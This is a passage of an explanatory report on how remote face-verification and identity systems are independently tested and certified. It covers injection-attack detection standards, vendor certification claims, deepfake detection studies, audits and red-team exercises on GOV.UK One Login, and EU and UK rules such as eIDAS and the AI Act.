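A "no" answer means only that one team failed in the time it had. As in PAD testing, evaluators can also miss an attack that works only occasionally, and the draft sets no minimum number of attempts for each attack. If an attack works one time in twenty, an evaluator who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only failures.

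Evaluators also have little time. A Substantial evaluation takes 25 person-days, including making the fakes and writing the report. The points system has a category for attacks that take more than 25 days to develop, but an evaluator could hardly discover one without tools from earlier work.

Under another rule, the laboratory doesn't have to make the false content if the evaluator can't get any injection method to work in the time allowed. A product can therefore get a perfect score without being tested on whether it recognises deepfakes. The rule is reasonable, because a deepfake that nobody can deliver does no harm.

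iProov's result may be of this kind. Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* reported that Ingenium spent 40 days on the evaluation without establishing a successful injection method. That is good evidence that iProov's product is hard to inject into. It is much weaker evidence that the product would catch a deepfake arriving by a route Ingenium didn't find. The title of a news item on the FIDO Alliance's site, FIDO Alliance's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*, suggests something broader. ISO has a separate project on testing deepfake detection itself, which ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* outlines.

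### Who has passed?

The French laboratory CLR Labs was early to offer the test. Its director, Kévin Carta, presented the draft specification at a talk listed in the European Association for Biometrics' *Presentation of the CEN CENELEC prTS 18099* (2024), and AFNOR proposed him to lead the ISO project. CLR Labs also issues certificates through its own certification body, so one firm can help write the rules, run the test and certify the result.

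CLR Labs evaluated the French vendor Unissey at the Substantial level, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification*. It then audited Keyless in July 2025, and FF News reported Keyless's claim to be the first to pass at the High level. In *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*, iProov calls its product the "first and only" one to achieve both CEN/TS 18099 High and Ingenium's Level 4. Both companies' claims can be true, because iProov's is about the combination.

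FaceTec (2025) lists a November 2025 test by Ingenium as "equivalent to" the High level, which is a weaker claim than having passed at that level. Identomat (Biometric Update, *CEN/TS 18099*), ShareID (Liang, September 2026) and Persona (November 2026) also announced results at the High level. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) added Idemia PS to the "exclusive ranks" of compliant vendors.

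At least seven vendors have announced a pass, or eight counting FaceTec. The number that have passed could well be higher, because there appears to be no single public register and the draft lets vendors keep their reports private. No one can calculate a pass rate either, since a vendor that failed has no reason to announce it.

These results also cover less than the headlines suggest. Persona's result covers its software for Android apps, Identomat's covers its software for iPhones, and FaceTec's covers one version of its Android software. If Ruth's bank also lets customers prove their identity in a laptop browser, it needs separate evidence for that route, which may be easier to attack.

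The level numbers are also inconsistent. High is Level 3 in the draft, but the FIDO Alliance's item describes iProov's result as "Level 2 (High)", and FaceTec also uses Level 2 for the test it equates with High. At iBeta, Level 2 means Substantial. A buyer should ask for the name of the level and the standard, and ignore the number.

### From a European specification to an international standard

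iBeta launched its own service in June 2026, offering tests up to the High level. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, explains that iBeta judges the product as a whole. An attack counts as stopped whether the injection detector or some other safeguard blocked it. David Yambay, iBeta's assistant director, recalled that its Level 3 test covers attacks of up to 49 points, whereas the draft has no upper limit for High. If he remembered correctly, two laboratories could award the same level after considering attacks of different difficulty.

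iBeta's announcement refers to "CEN/TS 18099:2025", but 2025 is probably the date of a national edition of the 2024 specification, not of a revision. Slovenia's edition has 2025 in its number, and DIN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) describes a German edition from February of that year. Both contain the 2024 text, so a certificate against the "2025" version is unlikely to reflect newer requirements.

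Demand for the test is growing, partly because European rules require some providers to be tested by the end of 2026 (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*). The number of qualified laboratories is also growing, according to *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* (Mayhew, 2026).

The specification is provisional, with an initial life of three years. ISO plans to publish its successor, ISO/IEC 25456, in 2027. The first working draft, ISO/IEC (2025), keeps the European levels and the rule that one repeated success counts as a vulnerability. Comments on that draft closed in June 2025, according to the project's status page, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Hughes expected a stable draft by January 2026. Earlier in 2026, Allgrove thought a mature standard was almost two years away.

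An internationally agreed minimum list of injection methods is under discussion. At present the laboratory chooses the methods, so two products with the same level may have faced quite different attacks. A common list would make results easier to compare. Vendors would also know which attacks to prepare for, much as they do in PAD testing when they get advance notice of the fakes.

### How well do the defences work?

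Vendors rarely publish error rates for virtual-camera detection. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the vendor Verigram in Kazakhstan, is an exception. Their web app requests a change in the camera's resolution and frame rate, then records the settings the camera reports, the video it delivers and how long the change takes. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one often responds faster or reports a change that never happened. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on these signs and ignored the camera's name, which attackers can easily change.

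The study used 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and kept a fifth of the data for the final test. Making the detector stricter had a serious drawback.

| Virtual cameras accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

A fifth of the attacks is only about 560, so the 68.3% figure depends on five or six accepted attacks and the 91.7% figure on less than one. Neither is precise, but the share of genuine attempts rejected clearly rises fast as the setting gets stricter. Even the most lenient setting would barely meet the 15% limit in CEN/TS 18099, and it would let through a tenth of the attacks.

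The detector's measured accuracy may also be too high. Of the 234 sessions on Linux computers, 225 were attacks, so the model could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising how cameras behave on Linux. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues found that more training data improved the results, and they recommend using the detector as one layer among several. Layering helps only if the other layers catch the attacks this one misses. The detector also doesn't address injection that doesn't use a virtual camera.

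Another defence is to ask for a movement that is hard to copy with a live deepfake. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this with six volunteers in 108 sessions, 36 genuine and 72 attacks. In the attacks, one of two public face-swap programs replaced the volunteer's face in real time, and a virtual camera fed in the result. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then made five to nine gestures in random order, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face with a hand. A deepfake detector that had not been trained on either program scored the video.

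The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random genuine session. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 during the gestures, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. Attackers also took about a second longer to complete a gesture, although some of that delay came from the face-swap software and would shrink on faster equipment.

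The complete system let through two of the 72 attacks and refused four of the 36 genuine sessions. That 2.8% attack success rate would be well within the FIDO Alliance's limit for presentation attacks. But under CEN/TS 18099, either attack could make the product fail if the evaluator could repeat it.

Not all the gestures helped the detector. Against one face-swap program, its AUC fell from 0.910 when people held still to 0.840 when they covered part of their face. Against the other, the same gesture raised the AUC slightly, from 0.847 to 0.882, which could be chance. An earlier study of 2022-era software had reported that covering the face was effective. The first program has a setting that keeps objects such as hands visible in front of the false face, and Firc and colleagues left it on. They didn't repeat the test with it off, so they can't be sure that the setting caused the drop, and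 six volunteers are too few to rank gestures reliably.

### How long does a pass stay meaningful?

The gesture study is small, but it shows a problem with any certificate based on a fixed set of attacks. A laboratory that used only the program without the hand setting would have found nothing wrong with the hand gesture. Its result would have been accurate for the attacks it tried, but it would have missed a program that was already public.

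A related problem with the points system is that an attack's score can drop after a product is certified. In the invented example, the attack fell from 40 points to 11 once someone sold a tool for it. A product that had passed at the Substantial level with that attack as a residual risk would now fail, even if the product itself hadn't changed. Such a drop is plausible, since Allgrove described an online community with 45,000 users that shares information about delivering these attacks. Yambay regards the adjustable points as a strength because the test becomes harder as attacks become easier. However, the harder test applies only to products tested later and doesn't affect certificates already issued.

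The draft states that an attack's level can change over time, but it sets no expiry date for a pass and names no event that requires a retest. Allgrove advises repeating the tests regularly and adding attacks designed for the particular product. Ruth's bank could at least ask when the laboratory ran the tests and which attacks it tried. The laboratory's report must state the number of attack types and explain how the testers made the false content, but the bank can read it only if the vendor agrees.

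## What do security audits, penetration tests and red teams examine?

Laboratory tests with masks and injected video don't cover most of the system around the camera, including the server that receives the result, the laptops of the people who run the system and the place where Ruth's selfie is stored. Four other activities examine those parts. Sellers tend to call all of them security audits, although each checks something different.

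| | Management audit | Code or design review | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company have sensible security rules and follow them? | What faults are in the software or its design? | Can a skilled attacker break into this part? | Can an attacker reach a chosen goal, and does anyone notice? |
| Scope | Departments and services the company names | Particular versions of particular components | Agreed apps, servers or devices | Much of the organisation, often including its staff |
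| Access | Policies, records, interviews | Source code and documents | Anything from a public web address to a working account | Often none at first |
| Usual length | Days or weeks, repeated yearly | Weeks | One to a few weeks | Weeks or months |
| Output | Certificate or auditor's report | List of faults by severity | List of weaknesses, with proof that they work | Account of the attack and of what the defenders saw |
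| Who sees it | Customers, sometimes under a confidentiality agreement | The client, occasionally the public | The client, sometimes a summary for customers | A few people at the client |

Suppose the bank's server has the fault described earlier and accepts a "check passed" message without confirming where it came from. A management auditor would see a code review policy and records showing that staff followed it, but would probably not find the fault. A code reviewer would have a good chance of spotting it if the contract covered the server as well as the app. A penetration tester might find it by forging such a message. A red team might get into the bank with a phishing email on the first day and never look at the identity check.

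### Checking how a company manages security

The management audits that vendors mention most are ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard that requires a company to identify its security risks, choose controls to deal with them and keep checking that the controls work. A certification body audits the company, issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, and makes a shorter visit in each year between full audits. SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an accountancy firm reports on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the controls' design on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, typically three months to a year.

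Auditors in both schemes work largely from samples. They might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that the company closed their accounts. This is useful because attackers can easily get in through a forgotten account, but neither scheme requires anyone to test whether a mask fools the camera. The company also proposes the scope, so a vendor's certificate could cover only its head office while a subcontractor elsewhere reviews the selfies. A SOC 2 report can list controls that failed, so Ruth's bank has to read the report rather than rely on the logo.

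The British government has its own scheme for critical systems, called GovAssure. Organisations first assess themselves against the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of 39 outcomes written by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Accredited outside reviewers then verify the answers, according to a minister's written reply in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025). The UK government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), a model of what reviewers produce, is 55 pages long and marked "official-sensitive", so real reports are unlikely to be public.

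The Government Digital Service (GDS) runs GOV.UK One Login, which people use to prove their identity and sign in to government services. The system has been through GovAssure. It relies on commercial face-checking technology and had over 16.6 million users by March 2026, according to GDS's *How GDS and DWP worked together to improve GOV.UK One Login* (2026).

In April 2025, Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk One Login yet to meet government cyber security standards* reported that One Login met 21 of the 39 outcomes, up from five a year earlier. Each outcome has several indicators of good practice, and a system that misses one indicator fails the whole outcome. The 18 missing outcomes could therefore be near misses or serious gaps, and the government hasn't said which. Still, One Login had been live since June 2022, and the business case written that year had described it as "underpinned" by the framework.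 GDS said it planned to meet the framework in full by the end of 2025.

It is not clear whether it did. In June 2025 the government refused to show Parliament the final assessment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). In January 2026 a minister still cited the 2024 assessment in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026). Computing's *MPs question security of digital ID system* reported that a whistleblower had alleged One Login would not pass key security tests until March 2026. In May 2026 an MP asked whether it complied. In a reply also published on Parallel Parliament, the minister gave no score and said that the team was working towards the newest version of the framework, under a new "enhanced profile". The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026), published in September, did not evaluate individual programmes.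 The score of 21 therefore seems to be the latest public figure, and a score against a newer version and a different profile would not be directly comparable.

An earlier internal review shows why it matters who assesses a system. In October 2023 the GDS chief information security officer listed and rated 24 risks in One Login. After consulting the team responsible for it, the reviewers lowered 13 of the ratings and raised none. Some of these changes may have been proper corrections, since the team knew the system better, but an outsider has reason to want a second opinion because every change was one the team would prefer.

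### Reading the code of an iris scanner

World, formerly Worldcoin, gives people a digital ID after a device called the Orb photographs their irises. The aim is to confirm that each user is a real person who hasn't signed up before. Tools for Humanity, which develops the Orb's software, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review it in August 2023. *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review* (Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap, 2024) describes six engineer-weeks of work by three consultants, who had the full source code and could log in to two test devices.

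They tried to break four claims about privacy and security. One was that the iris code, a numerical summary of the eye's pattern, is the only personal data that leaves the Orb unless the user opts in to sharing more. They found no weakness that an attacker could directly exploit to break these claims, but they reported 12 issues. The most serious was in a software library that reads QR codes. Every new user shows the Orb a QR code, so anyone could try to exploit a fault in that library.

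Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin* (2023) lists what happened next.

| Severity | Issues | Fixed | Partly fixed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Informational | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Undetermined | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a good record, and publishing it was more than most identity companies do. But the contract had a narrow scope, excluding the servers, the hardware, the interface to the chip that protects the device's keys, and anything a malicious employee might do. The consultants also didn't have time to test the neural-network code comprehensively. Their listed questions didn't include whether a fake eye would fool the Orb, so the review provides decent evidence about privacy but almost none about whether the Orb can detect impostors.

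The report was also out of date when it became public in March 2024. The consultants had reviewed version 3.0.10, but Orbs were by then running version 4.0.34, as Perala (2024) pointed out in *Worldcoin’s Biometric Data Handling is Solid, Auditor Reports*. The contract also didn't require the consultants to confirm that Orbs in the field ran the code they had read.

Another firm, Least Authority, has audited other parts of World's system. Its *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check* (2024) covers the method for checking whether an iris code is already enrolled, and lists one issue (outdated software components) and one suggestion. The issues in its *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) include a missing check that "allows multiple sign-ups", which World is supposed to prevent. The 2023 consultants could not have caught this because they examined only software on the Orb. To learn what the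 audits cover between them, readers have to compare the scope lists and look for gaps.

### Breaking in by agreement

Before a penetration test, the client and the testers agree on rules of engagement. These set out which systems the testers may attack, when and how, what they must do if they find real customer data, and whom to call if something breaks. Clients commonly forbid flooding a service with traffic, tricking staff and attacking suppliers. These bans are reasonable, but they prevent the test from covering methods a criminal could use.

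For Ruth's bank, the ban on attacking suppliers matters most. The bank can't authorise anyone to attack the vendor's servers, so unless the vendor agrees, the test stops where the selfie leaves the bank's own systems. The vendor may have had its own test, but that test doesn't cover the bank's systems. Both tests could therefore miss a fault in how the two systems exchange data.

The amount of help the client gives testers also affects how much they can examine. Testers who start with nothing spend much of their time working out things a developer could have told them in an hour. With documents and a working account, they get further in the same number of days, but the client learns less about how hard the first steps would be for an outsider.

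GDS told Computer Weekly that an independent company, accredited under the NCSC's CHECK scheme for penetration testers, tests the whole One Login service at least once a year. Many commercial tests have a narrower scope. GDS didn't include any results in its answer.

Microsoft commissioned a study that did become public. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Microsoft's offensive research team asked the security firm Blackwing Intelligence to evaluate the three leading makes of fingerprint sensor built into laptops. Blackwing tested a Dell, a Lenovo and a Microsoft Surface, with sensors from ELAN, Synaptics and Goodix. The researchers had to work out the makers' private communication protocols themselves, and they got past the fingerprint login on the machines.

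Dark Reading's *Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs* describes attacks that bypassed fingerprint login without a fake finger. The sensors read fingerprints well, but the link between the sensor and the rest of the laptop was weak. Testing the sensors with fake fingers would not have revealed this weakness. The attacks required physical access to a laptop whose owner already used fingerprint login, so they would suit a thief more than a remote hacker.

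Microsoft had designed a good protocol to protect the link, but it was switched off on two of the three devices tested, according to *Hakerzy omineli rozpoznawanie odcisku palca Windows Hello*, an article on the Polish technology site CentrumXP. A review of the protocol's design would not have revealed that it was off. Blackwing advised manufacturers to turn the protocol on and have outsiders check their work. Its chief executive said the sensor makers had since patched their chips, though Dark Reading couldn't confirm this when it published.

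### Would anyone notice?

A red-team exercise also tests the defenders, so it works best when few of them know about it. Cyberis, a security consultancy, ran one on One Login in March 2025. Computer Weekly's *Security tests reveal serious vulnerability in government’s One Login digital ID system* reported in May that Cyberis had found a way to compromise privileged access, the kind administrators hold, without the monitoring tools detecting it. The government asked the magazine to withhold the details while GDS worked on a fix. A spokesperson said such exercises were routine and that the government worked urgently to resolve any problems found.

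Whistleblowers from the programme gave ITV News more details that December. According to STV News' *Whistleblowers raise ‘extreme’ concern about security of government’s Digital ID*, a remote attacker put malware on a system administrator's device and reached sensitive parts of One Login without triggering an alert. The government replied that the red team had tried for several weeks and failed to get in, after which "we deliberately created a simulated scenario which gave them access to the system".

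These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Giving a red team a foothold is normal, as STV News notes. Real attackers may have years to find a way in, or may bribe someone inside. If the government's version is right, the exercise is fairly good evidence that One Login is hard to enter from outside, and one whistleblower's claim that "we have proved it can be compromised" needs qualifying. But the complaint was that nobody noticed the intruders once they were in, and the government's reply doesn't address that.

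The monitoring raised no alert about Cyberis, so it could also have missed earlier intruders. A lack of alerts before March 2025 therefore gives GDS only weak evidence that no one had broken in. There is no public evidence that anyone had.

Computer Weekly's *Government faces claims of serious security and data protection problems* reports that an insider raised security problems in July 2022, a month after One Login went live, including administrators' use of devices that didn't meet the required standard. GDS said in April 2025 that it had since put the recommended controls on staff devices in place. The exercise doesn't show that those controls failed, because the staged scenario may have skipped them. The full report would presumably settle this, but it isn't public.

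In January 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) published *Our approach to keeping GOV.UK One Login secure*, a general statement that mentions regular independent testing, including red-team exercises, and promises swift action on possible vulnerabilities. It gives no findings or framework score, and doesn't mention whether GDS has fixed the weakness that Cyberis found. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report would help attackers, but confirming that the monitoring now catches the same attack would help them very little.

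### What bug bounties add

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security faults. The company publishes a list of what they may attack and usually pays more for worse faults. Unlike a penetration test, a bounty has no end date, so it can catch faults introduced by later updates. It also attracts people with unusual specialities whom the company would not have thought to hire.

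Bounties suit some parts of an identity check better than others. Outsiders can probe the app and the public web addresses, but they normally can't read the server code or visit the office where staff review selfies. Testing the check with a stolen licence would be a crime. A bounty that draws no reports could mean that the product is sound, or that nobody has looked because the pay is poor.

Running a bounty alongside a penetration test does allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the testers find 12 faults and the bounty hunters find 10, with four on both lists. The hunters found a third of the testers' faults, so their 10 are perhaps a third of all the faults there are:

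Estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The two groups know of 18 different faults between them, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the groups worked independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, some faults are easier to find than others and both groups will tend to find those, so the number undiscovered is probably higher.

### AI tools that look for flaws

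In 2026 the British government tried using AI models to find flaws in its own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine organisations scanned public government code. They recorded 407 findings, some of which staff already knew about and had dealt with. The model usage cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. By December, a government trial had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026).

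Outsiders can do the same with public code. Kobie (2026) reports in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that a researcher at the security firm ControlPlane used Anthropic's Claude models on 349 codebases from 33 public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them. In one case, the Planning Inspectorate had left a working login credential on a public website for 18 months. A penetration test limited to the Inspectorate's own servers would have missed it.

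Large counts of flaws can overstate how many are real. The 2023 review of One Login included a count of 520,000 vulnerabilities from an automated (non-AI) tool. GDS later said that the tool had been running in debugging mode and that only about 0.07% of the alerts, roughly 360, were valid. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre also found that AI agents report possible flaws much faster than people can check them.

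None of these projects has publicly named an identity product in its results. One Login's code may have been scanned, since British government code is public by default, and the Coordination Centre describes a critical flaw in a repository behind an unnamed "key government digital service". Commercial vendors mostly keep their code private, so they would have to run the tools themselves or let an auditor do it, and would then decide whether to publish anything.

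The tools could be especially useful for finding faults between components. The Coordination Centre found that the models could trace a weakness from one service into another, which traditional scanners can't do. For Ruth's bank, though, someone would first have to gather the code for the whole chain, which belongs to several companies.

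## Which laws and rules require an independent assessment?

No general law in the EU, Britain, Australia or the United States stops Ruth's bank from buying a face check that no outside laboratory has examined. The strictest rules apply to a few kinds of provider, such as companies that issue legally binding electronic signatures. Most other rules are voluntary, apply only to government bodies, or leave it to the bank to confirm that the check works.

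### Qualified trust services in the EU

Suppose Ruth lives in the EU and signs her mortgage online. The EU's main law on electronic identity, eIDAS, gives a qualified electronic signature the same legal effect as one in ink. Only a qualified trust service provider, a company supervised by a national authority, may issue the certificate behind such a signature. The provider must first verify Ruth's identity, and if it uses a remote face and document check, an accredited assessor must confirm that the method identifies people "with a high level of confidence".

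*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (European Commission, 2025) adopts, with some changes, ETSI TS 119 461, a technical specification for identity proofing published by the European standards body ETSI (2025). The same rules cover qualified attestations, such as a digital proof that Ruth is a doctor. A provider may hire a specialist company to check Ruth's face, but the provider remains responsible for the result, and the specialist must also follow the specification and undergo an audit.

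ETSI defines two levels of identity proofing, Baseline and Extended. Qualified certificates under the current version of eIDAS require the Extended level, which imposes these duties when the check is remote.

| What needs testing | Standard | Who tests | First test due | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | ISO/IEC 19989-3 | Accredited laboratory | Before the end of 2026 | Every 2 years |
| Injection attack detection | CEN/TS 18099, High level | Accredited laboratory | Before the end of 2026 | Every 2 years |
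| Checks on physical documents | None named | Accredited laboratory or national authority, where designated | 19 August 2027 | Every 2 years |
| PAD error rates and face matching | ISO/IEC 30107-3 and ISO/IEC 19795-1 | No outside tester required | None given | "Systematically" |

The PAD duty requires an evaluation in the Common Criteria style. The usual iBeta letter, which covers ISO/IEC 30107-3, would not be enough, so a vendor that advertises only such a letter must still pay for an evaluation before a qualified provider can rely on its product.

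Repeating the test every two years also makes up for a weakness in CEN/TS 18099, which sets no expiry date for a pass. Between tests, ETSI requires the provider to keep its defences up to date with new threats. But the testing clauses don't specify whether the laboratory has to cover every route a customer can use. A provider with an Android app, an iPhone app and a web page might present a certificate for only one of them, and the auditor would have to notice that the other two weren't covered.

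ETSI sets no maximum APCER because, it says, the technology improves too fast for a fixed number. Instead, each provider declares its own goal, which must be at least as good as "industry best practice". ETSI's reason is fair, but the auditor must then decide what best practice is, when most vendors publish only their perfect scores. The provider's test results must meet its goal for attacks, but ETSI only recommends that they meet its goal for honest people. A provider could therefore turn away more people like Ruth than it promised and still conform.

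The specification also requires the use of software for Extended. A video call in which a trained employee compares Ruth with her licence without automated help qualifies only for Baseline, even though many people would trust it.

### Is the end of 2026 really the deadline?

ETSI's specification sets the end-2026 deadline for these tests, but the Commission regulation that makes the specification binding on qualified providers applies only from 19 August 2027. The Commission allowed 24 months to leave enough time for audits. The headline of Singal's article simplifies these rules by placing the end-2026 deadline "under eIDAS".

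A qualified provider with no laboratory results on 1 January 2027 would therefore not breach that regulation. It would need them by 19 August, with no further grace period, because the Commission did not change the specification's 2026 dates. A provider that claims today to conform to the specification itself has to meet the earlier date.

Two other rules could make the tests necessary sooner. Companies that were already qualified when the reformed eIDAS took effect in May 2024 could keep using the old methods of identification for two years, until 21 May 2026, as Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reported. Since then, an assessor has had to confirm that a remote method deserves a high level of confidence, and an assessor who needs a standard to judge by will probably use ETSI's.

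The other rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026), applies the same clauses on PAD and injection to one way of remotely enrolling users of the EU's new digital identity wallets. It came into force and began to apply in late April 2026. The end of 2026 is a legal deadline for companies that enrol people this way.

Both regulations cite the February 2025 version of the specification. ETSI is working on a successor, which was still a draft in July 2026 according to Innovatrics' vendor page *ETSI TS 119 461*. ISO plans to replace CEN/TS 18099 in 2027. Unless the Commission amends its regulations, providers will have to keep testing against the older documents even if laboratories have adopted better ones.

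### Who audits the provider, and what if it fails?

Under eIDAS, a qualified provider must have an accredited conformity assessment body audit it at least every 24 months, at the provider's own expense. The provider must send the report to the national supervisory authority within three working days, and the authority can also order an extra audit at any time. If the provider doesn't fix a failure, the authority can withdraw its qualified status, and its new signatures would no longer automatically count as equal to handwritten ones. National law must also allow fines, with a maximum for companies of at least €5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

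The provider chooses its auditor. Liang (2026), in *Signicat consolidates eIDAS compliance assessments under TÜV Austria*, reported that Signicat, an identity company that had made eight acquisitions, appointed a single body to assess all its eIDAS services. An auditor who sees the whole group may spot faults between its parts, but it also has a bigger client to lose. The supervisory authority is a useful check on this relationship because it receives the report even if the provider dislikes it, but nobody performs that role for a vendor that buys a laboratory letter.

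### The European digital identity wallet

A European digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds identity data from the state. Ruth could use one to open a bank account without taking another selfie. Many banks will have to accept wallets from late 2027. Wallets make enrolment more important, because an impostor who obtained one in Ruth's name could use it with many companies.

Every wallet needs a certificate before it can operate, under rules set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2981* (2024). Each member state sets up a certification scheme, and an accredited certification body assesses the wallet against it. The assessment covers the software, how the provider runs the service and how it enrols users. The Commission's list of threats includes an attacker who bypasses remote identity proofing. The wallet as a whole must resist attackers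 with "high attack potential", the most capable kind that eIDAS considers.

The certification body then has to keep checking:

- Every year, it checks that the provider's handling of updates and vulnerabilities works in practice.
- At least every two years, it assesses the wallet for new vulnerabilities.
- After five years at most, the certificate expires and a full evaluation is due. The Commission recommends doing this after four.

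A significant change to the wallet or a new threat can lead to a special evaluation between these dates. This schedule is much tighter than any the FIDO Alliance or iBeta imposes. The public also gets a certification report, but it only has to summarize the evaluation plan and the decision. The detailed assessment report, which includes any failures to meet the requirements, doesn't have to be public.

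Certification has some unavoidable weaknesses. The certificate doesn't cover Ruth's phone because the wallet provider didn't make it. The scheme must state its assumptions about phones, such as that they still receive security updates, and the wallet must check each phone against them. Certifiers may test only a sample of app versions and devices if they can justify the choice, so an attacker would look for a phone they left out. Since no wallet may operate without a certificate, the first evaluation has to rely on pilots and tests to judge how well the service runs.

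Evaluators can reuse other certificates, such as one for ISO/IEC 27001, but they have to check what each one covers, when it was valid and whether its issuer was competent and impartial. Ruth's bank would benefit from making the same checks on the certificates its vendors send.

If the certification body confirms that a security breach affects the wallet's conformity, it must suspend the certificate. If the provider doesn't fix the problem in time, it must cancel the certificate. But cancellation could disable every copy of the wallet. The Commission says certifiers should consider it only for flaws likely to affect reliability significantly. In a country with one wallet and millions of users, certifiers would be under great pressure not to cancel.

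#### Enrolling from home

The 2026 regulation on remote enrolment covers people who already have an electronic ID at eIDAS's middle assurance level, "substantial". They can reach the top level, "high", by adding a remote check of their face and document. People whose electronic ID is already at the top level don't need to prove their identity again.

The European Commission made this check stricter than ETSI's version in two ways. The software must take the reference photo from the document's chip, so a forger can't succeed just by changing the printed picture. The Commission also bars people from this route if their original electronic ID was issued based on an automated face comparison, because a deepfake that fooled the first check could otherwise be used again to fool the second.

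The chip rule allows providers to rely on passive authentication alone, which doesn't stop an attacker from reusing recorded data. Active authentication, which shows that the chip is not a copy, is optional. ETSI separately requires providers to check that the applicant possesses the document, so protection against reused data depends heavily on how well they do that.

#### Are the wallets ready?

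EU member states are expected to offer at least one certified digital wallet by the end of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA launches consultation on EU digital wallet certification*. ENISA wrote that no wallets had been deployed or certified in early 2026 and that it expected no security standard for them that year, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. In September, *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* (Burt, 2026) still described readiness as uneven.

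The national schemes are meant to be temporary. ENISA's *Draft Candidate EUDIW Scheme* (2026), published in March, is a first version of a common European scheme. Once the EU adopts a common scheme and a transition period ends, national schemes with the same scope will have to stop issuing certificates. Until then, one country's wallet could be certified under a stricter scheme than another's, and a bank in a third country would have to accept both wallets.

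### The AI Act mostly leaves face checks alone

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against poisoned training data, tampering with ready-made components, inputs designed to make the model err, and theft of confidential information. These requirements would cover many of the attacks on face matchers and liveness detectors if those systems counted as high-risk.

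However, the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, which includes comparing Ruth's selfie with her licence. The high-risk category mainly covers remote identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and systems that infer emotions or sensitive traits.

Besides verifying Ruth's identity, a vendor might search for her face among all previous applicants to see whether she has applied under another name. This isn't a one-to-one comparison, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply. But the Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and Ruth knowingly took the selfie, so the search is probably outside the category too. A vendor would want legal advice before relying on that.

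The exclusion makes sense if the main worry is surveillance, since Ruth is present and wants the system to recognise her. It makes less sense for security, because a face matcher that a deepfake can fool may seriously harm Ruth even if it never identifies a stranger.

A provider of a high-risk biometric system can assess the system itself if it follows official European standards in full. Otherwise, an independent notified body must assess the system, and its certificate lasts up to four years. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. A provider that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and authorities can order the system off the market.

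None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, partly because the standards were late. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, says the delay covers the sections that set requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. For biometric systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028.

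### Britain's trust framework

In Britain, a company can sell identity checks without a certificate. If it wants official recognition, it has to show that its service follows the UK digital identity and attributes trust framework, a set of government rules covering identity checks, security, fraud and privacy. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the scheme a legal basis.

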